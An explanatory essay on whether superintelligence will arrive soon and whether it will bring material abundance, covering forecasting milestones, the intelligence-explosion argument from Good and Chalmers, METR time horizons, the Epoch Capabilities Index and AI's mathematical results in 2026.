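# Will superintelligence arrive soon, and will it come before abundance?

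## What would count as superintelligence, and what would count as abundance?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive work, from mathematics and programming to law, medicine and strategy. Nobody has built it as of early December 2026. Abundance, which people often hope superintelligence will bring, is a large, widely shared rise in material living standards, so that most goods and services become cheap relative to incomes. Superintelligence could exist inside a single company's data centre without making ordinary households better off, so the two need separate definitions and measures, even though people often talk about them as one event.

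In the United States, "superintelligence" also has a second meaning, which is far less demanding than the one forecasters use. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The new term, "Super Intelligence", keeps the existing legal definition of AI, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, including email spam filters.

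### The milestones

"Much better than the best people" is too vague a definition of superintelligence to forecast. The most exact one in circulation comes from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group requires a superintelligence to exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and a typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. To measure such gaps, the group imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the same population, finds the rank the AI would hold among them, and converts that rank into standard deviations. It spells out this method for AI researchers in particular. If the best researcher at a company is three standard deviations above the median one, a superintelligent researcher is nine above the median. On a normal curve, about one draw in nine billion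 billion would reach that level. No test could check this directly, and the number is best read as a way of saying "very far above the best human."

Most forecasts are about milestones that come before superintelligence. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work at about human level. Definitions vary. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued over a possible bet in which AGI meant the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term, except to refer loosely to a group of milestones.

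The first of the group's own milestones is the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) says an AI company has reached it when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At that point people may still decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. The group calls this skill research taste, and an AI with both research taste and the coding ability is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says the test is whether the company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR could be mediocre in other fields, such as law or medicine.

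Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the 2025 model, a system qualifies if, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips to run that many copies. The restriction to remote jobs matters a good deal for abundance, because a TED-AI could exist while on-site work such as plumbing and nursing went on exactly as before.

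Writers use the term "superintelligence" in different ways. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies it to both a SAR and a TED-AI, both of which the AI Futures Project places below superintelligence. He also lists other events people may be counting down to, such as the first large effects on the physical world, or the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

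The choice of milestone can shift a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast for when unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task was 2047. The median for when all human occupations would become fully automatable was 2116. Some of this 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, since a machine that outperforms people at every task should also be able to do every job.

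### Three claims that people run together

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates what many people in AI now believe into three claims. The first, imminent recursive self-improvement, is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and this feedback will speed up progress dramatically. The second, imminent superintelligence, is that the feedback will quickly produce superintelligence. The third, imminent transformation, is that superintelligence will remake the world very soon after it arrives, rather than over decades, as electricity and the internet did.

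Each claim depends on the one before it, but doesn't follow automatically from it. Even if the first is true and AI takes over AI research, good ideas could become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In some of the AI Futures Project's own simulations, the acceleration fades for this reason, and superintelligence is delayed until more computing power is available.

It is just as possible to expect enormous capabilities and doubt the transformation. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas do, in Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, and they still call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. (They do not commit themselves to superintelligence in the strict sense, but their doubts concern the economy rather than the machines.)

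Williams distinguishes the direction of all three claims from their speed and scale. He considers himself a sceptic, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments are only about speed and scale: self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence more uneven, and change more gradual. Someone who expects all three developments over forty years disagrees with someone who expects them over four, but both disagree much more deeply with someone who thinks machines can never do such things.

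### Effective compute and median dates

Nearly every forecast uses the idea of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, and more efficient algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. A company that uses four times as much training compute, with algorithms three times as efficient, has raised its effective compute twelvefold.

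Multiplying the two factors puts all progress on one scale, so a forecaster can estimate how much effective compute a milestone would need and then project when a company will have it. Estimating the requirement is the weak step. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) first set it for the automated coder from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. They concede that nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. More training compute requires chips, buildings and electricity, but researchers can improve algorithms on the machines they already have. Self-improvement could therefore begin with software, before anyone builds another factory.

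The second idea is the median, the date by which a forecaster thinks a milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. It can differ from the year they consider most likely. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. They added a note saying so because readers had taken the title for a prediction.

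The two differ because forecasts of this kind have a long tail. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of the automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median, while the 90% date is more than fifty years after it. (Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates.) Forecasts are also conditional. The November 2026 dates from Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they would not be wrong just because a government halted AI training.

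### Measuring abundance

The usual measure of abundance is growth in real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces for sale in a year, adjusted for inflation. Forecasters who expect very fast growth call it explosive growth, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* puts at 30% a year worldwide.

Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, points out that predictions of AI's effect on growth range from an extra tenth of a percentage point a year to total growth above 20%. Such percentages are hard to grasp intuitively. Moll and Imas suggest first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. An economy that grows at rate *g* for *n* years multiplies by (1 + *g*)ⁿ, so doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6%.

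| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly today's rate in rich countries) | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7% | 10 | 2.8 times | 7.6 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Growth of 4 or 5% a year would be a historic boom, even if it sounds modest beside talk of superintelligence. If the boom is delayed, growth must be faster later to reach the same level by the same date. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires about 6% a year for the next ten, and a tenfold rise requires nearly 25%.

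A second measure is the level of income per person. According to *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, output per person was below $2,500 in today's money in the American colonies in 1776 and is about $70,000 in the United States now. It rose nearly thirtyfold, though growth averaged only about 1.3% a year. By this measure, rich countries already have what most people in 1776 would have called abundance, and they got there without explosive growth in any decade.

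Neither figure shows who has the money. If ten households each earn $50,000 and one of them rises to $550,000, total income doubles but the other nine are no better off. A third measure is therefore the share of people who can meet their needs cheaply, for instance those who spend less than a quarter of their income on food, housing, energy and medical care combined. The threshold is arbitrary, and no statistical office publishes quite this number, but it is the closest of the three to the ordinary meaning of abundance. It can also worsen while the other two improve. Coyle (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, describes a set of economic scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, the "extreme" one of which combines growth of 15.4% a year with 12% unemployment. Whether that counts as abundance would depend on how the unemployed were getting their income.

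### What output figures leave out

GDP counts what people pay for. If a free chatbot answers a question that someone would otherwise have taken to a lawyer for $200, spending on lawyers falls and the person is no worse off. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) propose supplementing GDP with a measure that captures such gains, called GDP-B (the B is for benefits). They estimate the value of a product by surveying people about how much money they would want in return for giving it up.

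Official figures can also lag. Steam power and electricity took decades to show up in them, as Diane Coyle recalled in a column for the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). Ordinary statistics make the AI sector hard even to isolate, yet *Measuring the AI economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that its quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,500% in 2024 and again in 2025. These estimates measure production, so they don't show how much better life became.

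Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that GDP has a more fundamental problem than missing data. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of the quantities of each good, weighted by each good's share of spending. Suppose an economy makes only food, and food grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music, so GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Eventually GDP is lower than it would have been without the quartet, even though people have just as much food and music as well.

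Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well across countries in the same year, or within one country across decades. But it is much worse for comparing possible futures, which is what AI forecasters use it for. A future full of new inventions could show slower GDP growth than one with vast quantities of what people already have. Trammell expects that self-replicating robots could make prosperity explode without GDP doing the same, or the reverse.

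*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) tries to measure welfare more directly, starting from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept one more annual death per 10,000 workers, they are valuing a statistical life at $10 million. That value depends on how good people expect the rest of their lives to be, including things that have no price, and on how much an extra dollar still matters to them. After correcting for the second factor, Trammell and Jones find that the lifetime wellbeing of Americans may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling under the conventional method.

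The result depends heavily on the interest rate used. With a rate four percentage points above the one on US Treasury bills, the same method shows wellbeing falling by more than half. In the baseline figures that Trammell and Jones presented in slides in March 2026, all of the gain comes before 1980. The measure then falls by about half a percent a year until 2024, although the personal computer, the web and the smartphone arrived in that period and few people who lived through it would describe it as a decline.

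## Why think machines could become far more capable than people?

The British statistician I. J. Good made the original argument for superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

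Much of this follows from the definition, since a machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual surpasses them at machine design too. It is harder to defend the claim that people could build the first one. Good's argument for it was mostly about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had suggested that the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more than one equal to the lizard, and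 a machine equal to a baby Newton only a little more than that.

Good could not check these prices, but they imply that progress does not suddenly become expensive at the level of human ability. Every later version of the argument needs this claim.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), rebuilt the argument so that a critic has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

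1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that might prevent superintelligence.

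Chalmers has two arguments that people can build human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so a close enough simulation of it would behave as a brain does. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, and people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. He concedes that a non-physical mind might steer the brain, or that evolution might have needed extraordinary luck, but he sees little evidence for either. He also sets aside whether such a machine would be conscious or truly understand anything, because he measures intelligence only by what a system does. Even Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is close, thinks responsible sceptics should not assume that human abilities rely on mysterious mechanisms that no machine could replicate.

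The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers observes, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate simulation of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. When Chalmers wrote in 2010, it was one candidate among several. Companies now use it to build all the leading AI systems, so this premise looks stronger than it did then.

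The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. This step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Self-improvement alone is not enough for an explosion, because the gains could shrink with each generation. If each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the one that designed it, capability grows a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never reaches 22%, even though every machine still builds a better one.

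Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis is thin. He points to Alan Turing, who he supposes was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single example from the very start of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries, so it doesn't show how long the pattern lasts. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right. Chalmers himself names the thesis as the most promising place to attack the argument, and whether returns to AI research diminish too quickly for an intelligence explosion is an empirical question.

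Even if the thesis is false, superintelligence could still arrive, but more slowly, if people extend the method themselves or with modest help from machines. That slower route requires capabilities above the human level to be possible.

### Is the human brain near a ceiling?

Some limits on the human brain have little to do with thinking. Good suggested in 1962 that the head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, and the body about as tall as the bones allow. A computer doesn't have these limits and can be large enough to fill a warehouse.

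In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten such advantages of digital minds. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while optical signals travel at 300 million metres a second. Signal speed also limits the size of a brain. If a signal has to cross a brain and return within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic one could be 1,500 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet.

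These figures are evidence of how much room physics leaves above the brain, but little evidence of how much of that room a real machine would use. A chip that runs ten million times as fast as a neuron does not think ten million times as fast as a person, because a brain does an enormous number of things at once. Good expected computers to gain a millionfold speed advantage over the brain, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably need massive parallelism to compete. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers.

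The advantages in software are less dramatic but probably matter more. A surgeon takes decades to train, and the next surgeon has to start from scratch. Once a program has learned surgery, its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. The copies can also share what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that periodically pool their memories, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. This works only if they store knowledge in a common format, which not all digital minds would. Neither copying nor sharing requires a machine to have thoughts that a person couldn't have.

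### Fast, numerous or better

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

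Speed alone would make a machine much more capable. Bostrom, quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), estimates that a simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed is equivalent to about four and a half years at biological speed.

For a more modest case, suppose 10,000 copies of a program exactly as good as one expert chip designer run at 50 times human speed. The human works 2,000 hours a year. Each copy works day and night, doing 1,200 hours of thought per calendar day, so in a year the whole group does about two million years of expert work. How useful that is depends on how far a project divides into parts that different copies can do at the same time. If a project would take the human ten years, or 20,000 hours of thought, a single copy could do that much thinking in about 17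 days.

| How the project divides | Human expert | One fast copy | 10,000 fast copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 years | 17 days | 17 days |
| All but a tenth of it | 10 years | 17 days | 40 hours |
| Completely | 10 years | 17 days | 2.4 minutes |

The table leaves out the time copies would spend coordinating, and it assumes the project requires only thinking. If the design needs a prototype that takes a factory three months to make, all the times in the table grow by three months, and the fast copies spend nearly the whole project waiting.

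Would this group count as a superintelligence? Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The copies pass that test, because anyone could talk to one of them. But they know only chip design, and they share the blind spots of the expert they match, whereas 10,000 different people would catch some of one another's mistakes. More copies won't help with a problem that needs an idea this expert would never have had.

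Such problems require quality superintelligence, the form for which the evidence is weakest. Human brains are only about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees would not have invented calculus, however many there were or however fast they thought. So a modest physical difference can produce a huge difference in ability. But this is only one example, and it covers abilities only up to the human level. Bostrom replies that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. The 10,000 copies, or copies of an AI researcher, could spend their two million years of work each year designing a better mind. This is Good's argument with many minds in place of one genius, and it depends just as much on how hard it is to design better minds.

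### Is there one thing to have more of?

The argument seems to assume that intelligence is a single quantity, like height, which many researchers deny. Even those who accept a general factor behind human test scores may doubt that it applies to machines, whose abilities needn't go together the way ours do. Thorstad grants the concept for the sake of argument, but shows that it can lead to odd results. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and it's hard to say what that would mean.

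Chalmers responds by making his argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only some ability G, where systems with more G can create systems with still more, and some other ability H that people care about and that increases with G. For example, G might be programming skill and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, both abilities will grow explosively unless something prevents it.

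This saves the argument but limits the predicted growth to abilities linked to G, and Chalmers accepts that the links are an open question. He finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would grow with G than that the ability to be happy would. A machine could be far better than people at writing software but no better than a sensible adult at judging whom to trust. It wouldn't be superintelligent as forecasters define the term, but it might well change the world.

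A related complaint is that "smarter than us" has no definition. In an account of a talk by Chalmers, carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Massimo Pigliucci objected that Chalmers consistently refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The 2010 paper does define them, but its comparison with a mouse is only illustrative. Chalmers also admits that choosing a different scale, such as a logarithmic one, can make the argument fail. So the objection has some force against claims about how far machines might surpass people, but much less against the claim that they could surpass people at all, which needs no scale. A machine that outperforms the best people in chip design, law, mathematics and medicine is more capable than people in the sense that matters here.

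### Must anyone know how to build it?

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi raises a different doubt in a 2026 video clip, which Olle Häggström transcribes in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026). She says there is no basis for the claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030, because it relies on machines soon building machines smarter than themselves. In her view, nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to do that, since anyone who could would already have built the smarter machine. She concludes that the idea is purely speculative and that there is no rational basis for concern.

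Häggström replies that Hattiangadi's reasoning would dismiss every future invention, because the only fact it uses about superhuman AI is that none exists yet. It would also dismiss economists' growth forecasts, which depend on new technology. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Häggström argues, Rutherford was justified, and the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons had no rational basis.

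The reply succeeds against the general argument, but it doesn't make superintelligence likely, since plenty of inventions that people once expected never came. A more direct answer is that builders don't need to know the operations. Human intelligence evolved without anyone specifying them. Good guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be a very large artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, and he declined to guess what principles its successors would use. Engineers now train neural networks without specifying how they should solve a problem. Williams recounts that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, although nobody had first written down the operations that would find the proof.

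Hattiangadi's case is stronger on 2030. The argument from principle gives good reason to think that human ability is not a ceiling, and that a machine of roughly human ability would soon exceed people through speed and copying. It doesn't show when that machine will arrive, and only the disputed proportionality thesis bears on how quickly quality would improve afterwards. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat more than half. He thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to continue. Good, using much the same reasoning, had thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000.

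## What do measured trends in AI ability show?

Good and Chalmers had no way to measure how fast machines were catching up with people. Forecasters now rely mostly on two measures: the time horizon, which expresses an AI's ability as the length of task it can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Both have risen quickly, and faster since 2024, but they depend heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

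### How METR measures a time horizon

The AI-testing nonprofit METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes, not the time the AI spends working. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully.

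METR first pays people to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. It then has an AI attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length:

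P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

Horizons are much shorter when higher reliability is required. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50% reliability but only one hour at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.53, and extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of eight seconds, though that figure is too unreliable to take literally. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

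A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR counts only work that can't be split up, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task.

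### How fast the horizon is growing

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon's doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, which METR calls seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161) and 89 days for those released since 2024. Williams cites METR's November update for a doubling time of three to four months since 2024.

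The estimates for individual models are much less certain than a smooth line on a chart makes them look. The figures below come from METR's January release, except those for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026) reported in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
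| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. With so few hard tasks, small decisions in the analysis make a large difference. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake whose correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. This correction probably explains why Todd gives 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and Cotra gives 12.

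When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Todd estimated the model's horizon at about 40 hours from its scores on other tests, but the longest task in METR's suite was 30 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and more open-ended work, but still reported that measurement was getting harder.

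In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that stretches every task by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, its recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

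Fithian (2026) raises a different objection in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian drops that assumption and finds that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so the trend since 2024 starts in the easier range and probably overstates the early progress. But growth stayed fast after models passed that range. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

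### How the doubling time changes the date

Suppose an AI had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026, and ask when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. That is a 167-fold increase, or 7.4 doublings. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

| Doubling time | 40 hours (a working week) | 167 hours (a working month) | 2,000 hours (a working year) |
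|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | January 2027 | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | July 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |

All three trends come from the same organisation's data, but the dates in the last column are more than two years apart. They also depend on the starting point. If the true horizon in February was at the bottom of its confidence interval rather than the top, the 2,000-hour date is 11 months later on the fastest trend and almost two years later on the slowest. At 80% reliability, the starting horizon is one hour, and the 2,000-hour date is October 2028 on the fastest trend and December 2031 on the slowest.

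It's hard to know which row to use because nobody is sure why the trend sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, suggests that the speedup may have come from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies can't keep multiplying the computing power they use for this once it takes up a large share of their budget, so the post predicts a return to the old pace in 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven would leave the horizon about ten times longer than it would otherwise have been, equivalent to about two extra years of progress at the slower rate.

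Others expect the horizon to grow faster still. Todd reports a common argument that once an AI can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for tasks lasting weeks, it should also be able to do tasks lasting months. One of Todd's readers replied that a junior developer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project of a million lines of code. That seems right about people, but it doesn't settle how quickly an AI would move from the shorter tasks to the longer ones. The table gives dates only for horizons, not for an automated coder or a superintelligence.

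### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops being useful once the best models score nearly full marks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets round this by linking many tests on one scale. By Todd's count in spring 2026 there were 37 of them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay critical of all such scales, gives the equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

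*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit below that difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Epoch AI looks for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests.

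The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI once gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, though the model hasn't changed. On the current scale, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports overall scores of 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also leads in mathematics, with a record 170, but trails Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Gaps this small are hard to interpret without error bars, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method that improves the index's error bars.

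The index also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier models and checking how well it predicts later ones. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon and a composite of mathematics tests. The best description was two straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The second line rises two to three times as fast as the first. The fourth measure came from a machine-learning test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, and it showed no acceleration, though with only about a year of data from before reasoning models. (Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically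 accelerating AI research right now*, reports from a METR investigation.)

The *y-axis* essay argues that two measures that sped up together may not confirm each other, because they may share a fault. People who write tests aim for problems that separate the current models from the next ones, so if their habits changed in 2024, both measures could have sped up for that reason. The essay also points out that nobody knows what equal steps in ability would look like. Measured in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 is nearly seven hours, more than all previous AI progress, which came to about five. Epoch's index covers much the same models, but on it steady progress looks like a straight line. There is no better reason to treat one scale as natural than the other.

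This is a good reason to distrust any claim that AI has become "ten times better". It doesn't cast doubt on whether newer models are better, since any sensible scale would rank old and new models in roughly the same order.

### What AI did in 2026

Test scores give little idea of what the top of the scale is like. Solutions to long-standing problems are easier to judge, and in 2026 AI solved some that people had worked on for decades.

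On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but told Zvi Mowshowitz's readers in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Williams notes that AI had already produced a computer-checked proof of another Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation offered a million dollars each.

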